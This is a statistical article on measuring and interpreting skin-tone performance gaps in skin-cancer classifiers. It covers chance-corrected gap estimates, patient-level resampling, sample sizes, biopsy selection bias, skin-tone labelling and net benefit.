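The variance between groups has a simple correction. For two groups, it amounts to this:

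average squared observed gap = squared true gap + SE₁² + SE₂²

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two results. Subtracting the last two terms removes the part that chance adds. In Bogotá, the squared sensitivity gap is 0.0093 and the two squared standard errors add up to 0.0100, so the corrected estimate of the gap is zero. The specificity gap shrinks from 12 points to about 4, while the precision gap hardly moves, from 41 points to 40.

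Bootstrapping these summaries makes the exaggeration worse, because each resample adds random variation to what is already in the data. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. The standard 95% bootstrap interval for that variance never contained zero in 1,000 repetitions. Applying the correction above to each resample didn't help. Only subtracting both sources of random variation worked, giving intervals that contained zero 99.7% of the time. On a real income dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's sensitivity differed by race and age. With both corrections, the researchers could no longer rule out that sensitivity was the same across groups.

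With only two groups, researchers can avoid the exaggeration more easily by deciding beforehand to report the lighter-skin score minus the darker-skin score, and keeping the minus sign if the result is negative. This signed difference has no upward bias, although it is just as uncertain as the unsigned one.

### Resampling patients instead of images

Lotfinia and colleagues used a test that accounts for the gap between groups expected by chance. They redrew their test patients at random, with replacement, 1,000 times and recalculated each group's result each time. They then subtracted the group's result on the full test set, which left only the random deviation. In each redraw, the difference between the largest and smallest deviations is a gap produced by chance alone. The p-value is the share of redraws in which this gap was at least as large as the real one, with one added to both the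 number of such redraws and the total so that the p-value is never zero.

They also calculated a critical value, the gap a result must exceed to have a p-value below 0.05:

critical value = average chance gap + 1.645 × standard deviation of the chance gaps

For AUC-ROC by skin type, the median critical value, the smallest observed gap that would count as statistically significant, was 0.074. That was before correcting for testing many models, which raises the critical value. Many studies would also miss a true gap of 0.074, because chance can shrink the observed gap as well as widen it.

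A published gap between patient groups can be smaller than the average gap that chance alone would produce. In one study of pathology slides that Lotfinia and colleagues re-tested, sensitivity for one type of brain tumour differed by 11 points between race groups, but the smallest group had only nine patients, and chance alone would produce an average gap of 12.5 points. In the Stanford skin study, ModelDerm's 29-point gap in sensitivity was significant with 48 cancers in the smaller group. When the comparison was limited to common diseases, the smaller group had 16 cancers and the gap of 20 points was not significant. DeepDerm's 40-point gap on the same 16 cancers was still significant, because even a small test can detect a very large difference.

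Resampling patients rather than images matters because images of the same patient are not independent. A classifier that mistakes a scar for cancer in one photograph will probably make the same mistake in another photograph of that scar. The chest X-ray test set from Beth Israel Deaconess has 44,636 images from only 11,179 patients, about four per patient.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested what happens when researchers ignore this by shuffling the race labels among patients, keeping each patient's images together. Gaps between the shuffled groups are due to chance, so about 5% of them should be significant if the test is sound.

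| Measure | False alarms when redrawing patients | False alarms when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

Treating images as independent would have produced a "significant" race gap in false positive rates about half the time when no gap existed. Across the actual models, the gap expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when estimated by resampling patients as when estimated by counting images. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the images contained less than a quarter of the information their number suggested.

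Skin image collections are harder to correct for repeated patients. For ISIC 2019, which had 7,636 test images of 4,179 lesions, Lotfinia and colleagues grouped images by lesion, but two lesions on one person could still be treated as unrelated. Fitzpatrick17k and Diverse Dermatology Images don't identify patients, so they had to count each image as a separate patient. If some people appear several times, the critical value of 0.074 for skin type is too low.

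### How many cancers a comparison needs

Suppose a classifier finds 95% of cancers on lighter skin and 85% on darker skin, so that it misses three times as many on darker skin. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects the gap. The number of cancers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² = 137

where 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. A slightly more careful formula gives 141, so about 140 is a fair target.

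If 2% of the lesions in a clinic are cancers, finding 140 cancers takes about 7,000 lesions in each group. Detecting the same gap in specificity would take 140 benign lesions per group, which the clinic would find among about 143 lesions. An audit in an ordinary clinic can therefore compare false-alarm rates long before it can compare missed-cancer rates.

Halving the gap in sensitivity between two groups roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 690 cancers per group, which at 2% prevalence means more than 34,000 lesions per group.

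Adding patients to the larger group does little to help detect a gap in sensitivity. With Bogotá's 79 cancers on lighter skin and 19 on darker skin, the true gap would have to be nearly 30 percentage points for a statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even with unlimited cancers on lighter skin, the gap would have to be more than 20 points, because the estimate for darker skin would still be based on only 19 cancers.

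The national melanoma rate among Black Americans is 0.9 new cases per 100,000 people a year, so 140 melanomas are a year's cases among about 16 million Black Americans. No single hospital can collect that many quickly. Including carcinomas raises the total, but a classifier could do well on carcinomas and badly on melanomas.

Some studies aim only to measure performance within one group, not to compare groups. André and colleagues found that classification studies typically need about 250 cases for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 with that precision takes almost the same number, but all of the cases must be cancers. *powerROC* (2025), which describes a sample-size calculator for AUC-ROC, recommends an interval no wider than 0.1. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, achieving that width for an AUC-ROC of 0.85 would take about 4,500 lesions, including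 about 90 cancers, in a clinic where 2% of lesions are cancers.

A study that is large enough overall may still include far too few patients from minority groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses the example of a model for acute kidney injury, where a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients, and most of them might never develop the disease. The paper suggests that researchers check how reliable the predictions would be for each group while designing the study, when they can still recruit more people.

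### Making the most of few cases

The easiest remedy is to print the counts and an interval next to each group's result. For example, "79% (15 of 19, interval 57% to 91%)" is much harder to misread than "0.789".

Results for small groups are worth reporting even when the intervals are wide. A wide interval at least shows readers that the classifier's performance for that group is still uncertain, and the result can be combined with later studies. Some guidance can be read as allowing researchers to leave small groups out. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* says researchers should be expected to report results by sex and ethnic group, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". Lum and colleagues argue that dropping small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

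Pooling neighbouring skin types puts more cancers in each test group. Morales-Forero and colleagues pooled types IV to VI, and Lotfinia and colleagues pooled V with VI. But good performance on the most common type in the pool can hide poor performance on the rarest. Suppose a test set has 60 cancers on type IV skin, 30 on type V and 10 on type VI. A classifier that finds 90% of the cancers on types IV and V but only 60% of those on type VI would have a pooled sensitivity of 87%.

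A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling groups and keeping them apart. It assumes that the groups' true sensitivities are scattered around a common average, and pulls each group's result towards that average:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²), and τ is how much true sensitivity typically varies between groups. A group with few cancers has a large standard error, so w is small and the estimate moves a long way. Lum and colleagues point out that statisticians already use such models, known as random-effects models, to combine medical studies of different sizes.

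In the Bogotá data, the estimated gap depends heavily on τ. If τ is 5 points, the estimated sensitivity becomes 0.88 on lighter skin and 0.85 on darker skin, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. If τ is 10 points, the gap is 6. Two groups are too few to tell which value is right. The correction for chance described earlier puts τ at zero, which would give both groups the overall rate of 0.867 and make the gap disappear only because there were too few cancers to measure it. With dozens of groups, for example skin types across many hospitals, τ can be estimated well enough to use. Even then, the smallest group's estimate will move furthest towards everyone else's. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it is bad for patients in a small group where the classifier really does fail, because the estimate understates the failure.

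Enriched sampling means deliberately collecting more cancer cases from small groups, which adds new data instead of rearranging existing data. A hospital can take 140 cancers on darker skin from its archive, if it has that many, without photographing 7,000 lesions. For a chest X-ray test set, Sutariya and Petersen drew 35 positive images, or all available if there were fewer, for each of 11 labels in each of five race groups. They kept one image per patient, so no patient was counted repeatedly. But 35 images still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. If a model found 28 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 64% to 90%.

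Researchers choose the share of cancers in an enriched test set, so they have to recalculate precision for the prevalence in a real clinic. Archived cancers may also be easier or harder to recognise than those a clinic normally sees.

Dividing patients into more groups increases the number of comparisons. Six skin types make 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level carries a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two groups don't differ. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares each group with a single opposite group instead of with every other group, and it uses a stricter threshold for significance as the number of tests grows. Morales-Forero and colleagues ran 35 tests, one for each of seven measures on five networks, so one or two significant results would be unsurprising even if the groups were identical. ResNet50's precision gap would still be clearly significant after correcting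 for the number of tests.

### Testing for equality

A gap that isn't statistically significant is often reported as if the groups had been shown to be equal. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find nothing because there is no disparity, because it looked at the wrong features, or because a group was too small, and the printed result looks the same in each case. They tested their audit method on synthetic data covering 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as race and insurance. The size of the gap for a characteristic correlated only moderately with how often the gap reached significance (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could have detected, which suggests that whether a gap reaches significance depends partly on how many patients the audit has for that characteristic.

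An equivalence test starts by assuming that the groups differ. Researchers first set a margin, say 5 points of sensitivity, and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval for the gap falls within it. A small test then gives a result of "not shown" instead of suggesting that the groups don't differ. At the usual 5% level, the test uses a 90% interval. For ResNet50's sensitivity gap in Bogotá, that interval runs from 4 points in favour of darker skin to 29 points in favour of lighter skin. The network could pass only with a margin of about 30 points, which no clinic should accept.

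In the audit that Morales-Forero and colleagues propose, experts set a tolerance in advance for differences between each group's result and the overall result. They mention that bootstrapping could supply confidence intervals, but the audit doesn't require the interval to stay within the tolerance. A classifier could therefore pass because the groups' results happened to be similar in a small test. Comparing each group with the overall result also understates how much the larger group differs from the smaller one, because the larger group supplies most of the overall result. ResNet50's sensitivity differed from the overall figure by 2 points on lighter skin and 8 points on darker skin, although the two groups were almost 10 points apart.

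Showing that a classifier has nearly the same sensitivity in two groups takes even more patients than finding a large gap. If the true sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups, a study needs about 620 cancers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the two sensitivities are within 5 percentage points of each other. If 2% of lesions are cancers, that means 31,000 lesions per group. A one-sided test, which would show only that sensitivity is not more than 5 points lower on darker skin, needs about 450 cancers per group.

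A margin of 10 points brings the two-sided requirement down to about 155 cancers per group, which several hospitals could collect together. But a classifier could then miss one cancer in ten on lighter skin and almost two in ten on darker skin and still count as equivalent. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, since almost any classifier can pass if they choose it afterwards.

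## How test images are chosen and labelled

A larger test set gives narrower confidence intervals, but it doesn't correct for one group's lesions being harder to classify than another's. Sensitivity and specificity change with the lesions tested, though researchers often treat them as fixed properties of a classifier because, unlike precision, they don't depend directly on the share of cancers. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE, the program that won ISIC's 2020 competition, on 1,571 lesions from seven German university hospitals. They used the same decision threshold throughout, yet specificity ranged from 33% at one hospital to 80% at another. They had set the threshold on 339 lesions from an eighth hospital, aiming for a sensitivity of at least 85%, and sensitivity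 at the other seven was 92%.

### Which lesions doctors biopsy

Most test sets that rely on biopsies contain only lesions that a doctor thought worth removing. If doctors biopsy one group's lesions at a lower level of suspicion, that group's test set will include more cancers that are hard to spot and more benign lesions that look harmless.

Suppose two patient groups have 1,000 lesions each. The lesions are the same in both groups, and so are the classifier's calls:

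| Doctor's suspicion | Cancers | Cancers flagged | Benign lesions | Benign lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 38 | 60 | 30 |
| Medium | 15 | 9 | 185 | 37 |
| Low | 5 | 1 | 695 | 28 |

Across all 1,000 lesions, sensitivity is 80% (48 of 60) and specificity is 90% (845 of 940). But suppose doctors biopsy high- and medium-suspicion lesions in group A, and only high-suspicion lesions in group B. Among biopsied lesions, sensitivity is then 85% in group A (47 of 55) and 95% in group B (38 of 40), while specificity is 73% in group A and 50% in group B.

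The classifier treats the two groups identically, but an auditor would conclude that it finds cancer better in group B and raises far more false alarms there. The classifier would miss 12 cancers in each group, but the test records eight of them in group A and only two in group B, where doctors never biopsied the other ten. The classifier can therefore appear to work well for a group whose cancers doctors often overlook.

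Comparing only lesions that doctors considered highly suspicious would remove the false difference, as long as the doctors had recorded their suspicion before the biopsy. Matching patients by diagnosis, sex and age, as the Stanford researchers did for Diverse Dermatology Images, helps less because two melanomas in matched patients can still differ in how obvious they were.

Some evidence suggests that skin colour affects who gets a biopsy. In an experiment with 296 dermatologists, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* found that they would biopsy eczema and pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash, more often on dark skin than on light skin. But they would biopsy cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can resemble a rash, less often on dark skin. We can't tell from these results which way the difference would go for moles and melanomas.

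How often biopsies find melanoma also varies with age. *Screening children and adolescents for cutaneous malignant melanoma* reports that doctors biopsied about 602 patients for each melanoma found at ages 10 to 19, 107 at ages 20 to 39 and 66 at ages 40 to 59. Doctors may be quicker to biopsy younger patients, but melanoma is also rarer in the young, so fewer of their biopsies could find one even if doctors applied the same standard at every age.

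Selection has an even larger effect when the results of the test under study determine who gets a biopsy, a problem called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 91% (50 of 55) and its specificity is 58% (35 of 60).

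The standard correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, reversing the first impression. But the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few cancers, because each one found after a normal scan counts as ten. With two such cancers instead of five, it would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. A clinic that uses a classifier to decide whom to biopsy will have the same problem when it measures the classifier's accuracy.

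Even studies that collect new patients usually include only certain kinds of lesions. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 such studies and found that nine included only pigmented, mole-like or suspicious lesions. They expect this selection to have inflated sensitivity and lowered specificity, as it does in both groups of the example above.

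A biopsy doesn't always settle the diagnosis either. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists all agreed on only 424 of 792 lesions, and they disagreed especially often about early melanomas. If one in ten lesions labelled melanoma were really benign, a perfect classifier would seem to have a sensitivity of 90%. In the United States, a larger share of melanomas is diagnosed early in white patients than in other patients, so label errors may make classifiers look worse for white patients than they really are.

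### Different cancers in different groups

Some melanomas are harder to recognise than others, and the mix varies between groups. According to *In Vivo Reflectance Confocal Microscopy Applied to Acral Melanocytic Lesions*, acral melanoma accounts for 1% to 7% of melanomas in white people, up to 58% in Asian people and 60% to 70% in non-Hispanic Black people. The ADAE study is one of the few to report sensitivity by subtype:

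| Melanoma subtype | Cases | Found by ADAE | Found by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial spreading | 278 | 266 (96%) | 228 (82%) |
| Nodular | 57 | 55 (96%) | 56 (98%) |
| Lentigo maligna | 45 | 41 (91%) | 27 (60%) |
| Acral lentiginous | 19 | 17 (89%) | 16 (84%) |
| Combined forms | 18 | 17 (94%) | 12 (67%) |
| Other | 236 | 206 (87%) | 140 (59%) |

Nineteen acral melanomas are too few to show how much the subtype mix affects ADAE's sensitivity. ADAE found 17 of the 19, and 92% of the other melanomas. At those rates, its sensitivity would be 92% in a group where 5% of melanomas are acral and 90% in a group where 65% are. But the confidence interval for 17 of 19 runs from 69% to 97%. At the lower end, sensitivity in the second group would be 14 percentage points below that in the first, and at the upper end about 3 points above.

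On acral melanoma, ADAE classified 17 of 19 cases correctly and the dermatologists classified 16 of the same 19 correctly. Heinlein and colleagues call this difference significant, with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁰. No sensible test on 19 cases could give a p-value that small. They seem to have treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as 1,000 separate observations. The paper repeatedly reports a p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵, which their test gives for 1,000 pairs that all differ in the same direction.

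The 19 cases also can't represent acral melanoma as a whole. The study excluded lesions under the nails, where some acral melanomas grow. Only five of its 1,571 lesions were on type V or VI skin, and one of those was a melanoma.

Benign lesions also vary in difficulty. ADAE correctly cleared 67% of all benign lesions but only 7 of the 18 on palms or soles (39%). On palms and soles, dermatologists look for pigment that follows the ridges of the skin, a pattern with a specificity of 99% for melanoma in a Japanese study. An article on MDedge, a medical news site, warns that harmless pigmentation in Black people can show the same pattern, so relying on it could lead to needless biopsies in up to half of Black patients with benign dark patches on their soles.

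Software can make the same mistake. Mitre, Hosein and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, studied benign acral lesions in Black patients. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, the AI's specificity was between 0% and 4.3% at a threshold meant to catch 95% of melanomas. This failure would barely affect the results on a general test set with few acral lesions.

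Case mix can also lower measured accuracy for lighter-skinned patients. *Plantar acral melanoma* (Garcia, Gontijo and Bittencourt, 2024) found that in a Brazilian series of 48 acral melanomas, 20% of those in lighter-skinned patients had no pigment, compared with 7.7% in darker-skinned patients. In a separate study, ADAE detected 37.5% of unpigmented melanomas and 93% of pigmented ones. Both studies had few unpigmented melanomas, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

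### Who counts as dark-skinned

The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, which a photograph doesn't show. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, point out that a tan changes a person's skin tone but not their Fitzpatrick type. They also note that the original scale had no categories for darker skin, and that the current one still divides light skin more finely than dark skin.

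Errors in labelling skin tone distort results most for the smaller group. Suppose a test has 960 cancers on light skin and 40 on dark skin, and labellers put 5% of each in the wrong group. The "dark" group then contains 38 cancers on dark skin and 48 on light skin. If the classifier's true sensitivity is 90% on light skin and 70% on dark skin, the measured gap will be about 9 points instead of 20.

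Some researchers compute skin tone from the pixels instead. The usual measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

Here L is the lightness of the skin and b is its yellowness, which is negative if the colour is bluish. A larger angle means lighter skin. With L at 70 and b at 5, the angle is 76°, which counts as very light skin.

Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, compared four ways of computing this angle for the HAM10000 images. One method handled bluish light wrongly. If b changes from 5 to −5 in the example above, the formula gives −76°, which counts as very dark, although the skin is just as bright. A version of arctan that accounts for the sign of b gives 104°, which is still very light. This correction alone moved about 22% of the images from a darker band into the lightest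 one.

The choice of skin-tone labelling method changed the fairness result. Kalb and colleagues grouped one classifier's predictions by three versions of the skin-tone labels. With the first, balanced accuracy fell as skin got darker. With the second, it was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin. With the third, it was lowest for the lightest skin and tended to rise as skin got darker.

Two of the methods both labelled about 99% of the images as fairly light skin. A dermatologist examined the eight images they labelled as dark and judged that these were probably dark photographs of skin no darker than type III. HAM10000 may therefore contain no skin of types IV to VI, in which case the Bogotá researchers' estimate of about 5% is too high. A "skin tone" gap measured on this collection could instead be a difference between well-lit and badly lit photographs.

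The number of skin-tone bands also affects the measured gap between groups. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) computed skin tone from pixels and compared results for three bands and six. They tested four networks on HAM10000 and BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona. For ResNet50 on BCN20000, the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst bands grew from 26.0 points with three bands to 35.3 with six. Averaged over all networks and both collections, it grew from 20.9 points to 28.6.

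Some of that growth is inevitable. Splitting each of three bands in two can't shrink the gap between the best and worst bands, because a band's sensitivity is an average of its two halves. One half of the best band must do at least as well as the whole band, and one half of the worst band must do at least as badly. As expected, Paxton and colleagues found wider gaps with six bands in every comparison.

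Chance could account for much of the 9.3-point increase. Suppose true sensitivity is 88% in the best band and 62% in the worst, and each band is split into two halves with the same true sensitivity. Chance would then widen the gap by an average of about 8 points with 30 cancers in each half, or about 5 points with 100. The researchers averaged five training runs for each network, which reduces random variation from training but not from which patients were in the test.

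Chance is a less convincing explanation for the original 26 points, unless one of the three bands had very few cancers. The researchers warn that their estimates may be unstable because few images show darker skin. They propose replacing the bands with a smooth curve of accuracy against skin tone. This removes the arbitrary boundaries, but the curve still depends on a pixel measurement that lighting can distort, and it is based on few images at the dark end.

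Shah and colleagues instead studied how finely to divide patients when training a separate network for each group. A network trained on types I and II had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 on those types, compared with 0.84 for one trained on the same number of images from types I to IV. These results are of limited use for reporting gaps, because the malignant images from Fitzpatrick17k, the study's main source, were all carcinomas, and the test set had only 25 malignant images per group. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times, but each run needed 215 images of types V and VI and only 216 were usable, so the repetitions added almost no new evidence about darker skin.

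They also found that a network trained on equal numbers from each group did better on dark skin than on light skin, with an AUC-ROC of 0.93 on types V and VI and 0.83 on types I and II. The selected carcinomas may have been easier to recognise in the photographs of darker skin.

### Age, body site and hospital

A gap between skin types can also come from something else that differs between the patients. ADAE's results varied with several characteristics that an audit of skin type might ignore:

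| Characteristic | Lower specificity | Higher specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 57% (over 74) | 78% (under 35) |
| Sex | 65% (men) | 71% (women) |
| Body site | 39% (palms and soles) | 73% (front of torso) |
| Lesion diameter | 44% (over 15 mm) | 83% (3 mm or less) |
| Hospital | 33% | 80% |

If the darker-skinned patients in a test were mostly young and the lighter-skinned patients mostly old, ADAE would probably raise fewer false alarms on darker skin even if skin colour made no difference.

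Sensitivity depends on lesion size. The classifier ADAE detected 72% of melanomas up to 6 mm across and 95% of larger ones. At those rates, if 40% of one group's melanomas are small and 10% of another's are, sensitivity would be 86% in the first group and 93% in the second. A group whose melanomas doctors find late, when they have grown, could appear to benefit more from the classifier.

These characteristics also vary together. ADAE ranked lesions better on type IV skin (AUC-ROC 0.985) than on type I (0.865), although there were only nine melanomas on type IV skin. The hospital with the lowest specificity had mostly patients with types I and II, who were also slightly older than patients at the other hospitals and had larger, more often unpigmented lesions. The overall results can't show how much of the difference between types I and IV is due to skin colour.

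Few fairness studies look at hospitals or equipment. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of AI in healthcare. Of these, 90% grouped patients by demographic characteristics such as sex or race, 14% by clinical ones, and 5% by hospital location or scanner. The records needed to group patients often don't exist. Only about a third of the 54 public skin-image collections that Alipour and colleagues reviewed recorded age.

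Researchers can sometimes balance the test set beforehand. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately skew the age and sex of patients in the training images but keep the test set balanced on both. Changes in a group's results then reflect the training rather than differences in the test patients. Balancing many characteristics at once is much harder, especially when cancers are scarce.

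### What a gap between groups can show

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, even with unlimited data. They consider an ideal classifier, whose score equals the true chance of disease given its inputs. When groups differ, even this classifier will usually perform differently in each. A performance gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that better training would have closed it.

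Whether to expect a gap in sensitivity and specificity depends on how the groups differ. If cancer is rarer in one group, but cancers look the same in both groups and so do benign lesions, a classifier that takes no account of group will have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. If cancer is equally common but looks different, for example because more of one group's melanomas are acral, even the ideal classifier's sensitivity and specificity may differ between groups. In skin photographs, a classifier can often infer the group from skin colour. The ideal classifier's scores would then be calibrated in each group, but its sensitivity and specificity could still differ between them.

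Selection for biopsy is harder to deal with. If doctors choose lesions only by what the photograph shows, scores that are calibrated for each patient group among biopsied lesions should stay calibrated in the clinic, even though sensitivity and specificity change. If doctors also use information about the cancer that isn't in the photograph, such as a patient's report that a mole has grown, the scores may be calibrated in the test but not in the clinic. An auditor can't detect this from the biopsied lesions alone and has to know, or assume, how doctors chose them.

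Pfohl and colleagues recommend continuing to report results for each group but adding a controlled comparison. The auditor picks a characteristic that might explain the gap between a group's result and the overall result, such as lesion size, and reweights all the patients so that their mix of lesion sizes matches the group's. The difference between the group's actual result and the reweighted result is the part of the gap that lesion size doesn't explain.

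This can be done roughly for the hospital where ADAE's specificity was 33%. ADAE did worst on benign lesions over 15 mm across, correctly classifying 44% of them as benign. Even if all 27 benign lesions at that hospital had been this large, the expected number classified correctly would be about 12, but the actual number was nine. Size could therefore explain much of the shortfall from the overall specificity of 67%, and the remaining difference of three lesions could easily be due to chance.

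A gap can harm patients even when it can be explained. Suppose a classifier misses half of all acral melanomas, whatever the patient's skin colour. A comparison that controlled for subtype would show no gap between Black and white patients, yet the classifier would miss a far larger share of melanomas in Black patients, whose melanomas are more often acral. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish unavoidable errors from those caused by poor training, for instance on too few acral images. They have tested it only on simulated data and US census records, not on medical images. A skin-cancer audit would soon have too few cases to use it, since dividing ADAE's 19 acral melanomas by age and hospital would leave most categories with one or none.

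## Weighing missed cancers against needless biopsies

Even a precise measurement of a gap doesn't show how much harm the gap does. On darker skin in Bogotá, ResNet50 missed 4 of 19 cancers and raised 16 false alarms. People most concerned about missed cancers will judge the classifier by its sensitivity, and those more worried about needless biopsies by its specificity. Others prefer precision, or want the classifier to report a risk and leave the decision to the patient and doctor.

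### Sensitivity first

The argument for sensitivity is that a missed melanoma can spread and kill, whereas a needless biopsy usually leaves a small scar. Patients with darker skin also tend to be diagnosed later and die more often. If a classifier misses a larger share of their cancers, it adds to a delay that already leads to deaths. Morales-Forero and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a tool trained mostly on lighter skin calls a dark-skinned patient's lesion benign, which may delay treatment. They suggest that if errors harm small groups more, developers may have to give those groups extra weight when training or choosing a model.

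Missing a melanoma is clearly more harmful than doing a needless biopsy, but the difference is not clear for every lesion a test counts as cancer. The malignant class in Bogotá also included basal cell carcinoma, which rarely kills, and actinic keratosis, which is not yet cancer. The published results don't show which of these conditions ResNet50 missed. Missing four melanomas would be far worse than missing four keratoses, but the sensitivity would be 79% either way.

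There is also little direct evidence that classifiers save lives. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* notes that studies have measured short-term accuracy rather than long-term outcomes in cancer registries. Some of the delay in diagnosis also happens before a classifier could help. Morales-Forero and colleagues list poor access to care, the belief among some people with darker skin that they can't get skin cancer, and gaps in doctors' training as causes. A classifier might make up for some of the gaps in training, but it can't help a patient who never sees a doctor.

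Sensitivity can't be the only goal, because a program that flags every lesion has a sensitivity of 100%. VGG16 came close to doing this on darker skin in Bogotá. Anyone who objects to flagging every lesion accepts that enough needless biopsies can outweigh a missed cancer, so the remaining question is how many.

### Specificity and the harm of false alarms

Most people whose lesions a classifier checks don't have cancer, so the only error it can make for them is a false alarm. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions on lighter skin and 1,000 on darker skin, with 20 cancers in each group. At its Bogotá error rates, ResNet50 would raise about 280 false alarms and miss about two cancers on lighter skin, compared with about 402 false alarms and four missed cancers on darker skin. The gap in specificity therefore does more harm than the gap in sensitivity, unless a missed cancer is more than about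 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

A false alarm can bring an anxious wait, a bill, a biopsy and a scar, and it takes up an appointment that someone else may need. Keloids, raised scars that grow beyond the original wound, are more common in people with darker skin and often come back after surgery. False alarms might therefore do more harm to patients with darker skin even if specificity were equal across skin tones.

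Overdiagnosis is another harm of looking harder for cancer. Some melanomas would never have caused symptoms, and patients who have them removed go through surgery, follow-up and worry without benefit. Specificity doesn't measure this harm, because pathologists label these lesions melanoma and evaluations count them as correctly detected cancers. Flagging them raises a classifier's sensitivity, which is a reason to distrust high sensitivity.

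Those who favor sensitivity can reply that a positive result doesn't have to lead to a biopsy. If a dermatologist first examines the lesion with a dermoscope, many patients with false alarms will need only an extra appointment. That makes each false alarm less harmful, but a clinic with few dermatologists may struggle to see several hundred extra patients.

### What a call tells the patient

Van Calster and colleagues consider precision and negative predictive value more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity because patients and doctors know the model's call before they know the diagnosis. After a positive call from ResNet50 in Bogotá, the chance of cancer was 90% for a patient with lighter skin and 48% for a patient with darker skin. A doctor who quoted the overall precision, 78%, to both patients would understate the first patient's risk and overstate the second's.

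This is a good reason to report precision for each group at the clinic's own cancer prevalence, but not to call the difference unfair. A doctor who would biopsy any lesion with at least a 20% chance of cancer would biopsy after a positive call in either group, despite the 41-point gap in precision.

The negative calls matter more here. Among the lesions that ResNet50 called benign, 15% of those on darker skin (4 of 27) and 31% of those on lighter skin (9 of 29) were cancers. The same doctor could accept the negative calls on darker skin but would still have to biopsy the lesions on lighter skin, because their risk was above 20%. The classifier would therefore make no difference for the lighter-skinned patients, whose lesions would be biopsied whatever the call.

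Low precision can still do harm indirectly. If about half of the positive calls on darker skin are wrong, doctors may start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts missed cancers and false alarms on one scale. A doctor first decides on the lowest risk of cancer that justifies a biopsy, called t here. If t is 20%, the doctor accepts up to five biopsies to find one cancer, so four false alarms count as much as one missed cancer. In general, each false alarm cancels out t / (1 − t) of a cancer found:

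net benefit = (cancers found − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / all lesions

Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold t be chosen for medical reasons. Some researchers instead pick the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats the two as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is above 10%, which means accepting nine needless operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5%, which means accepting 19 needless operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5.

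A useful classifier has to beat two policies that need no classifier, namely referring everyone and referring no one. Morales-Forero and colleagues did not calculate net benefit, but it follows from the counts for ResNet50. With t at 20%, the comparison with referring everyone is:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of ResNet50 | (70 − 8/4) / 107 = 0.636 | (15 − 16/4) / 58 = 0.190 |
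| Net benefit of referring everyone | (79 − 28/4) / 107 = 0.673 | (19 − 39/4) / 58 = 0.159 |
| Difference | −0.037 | +0.030 |

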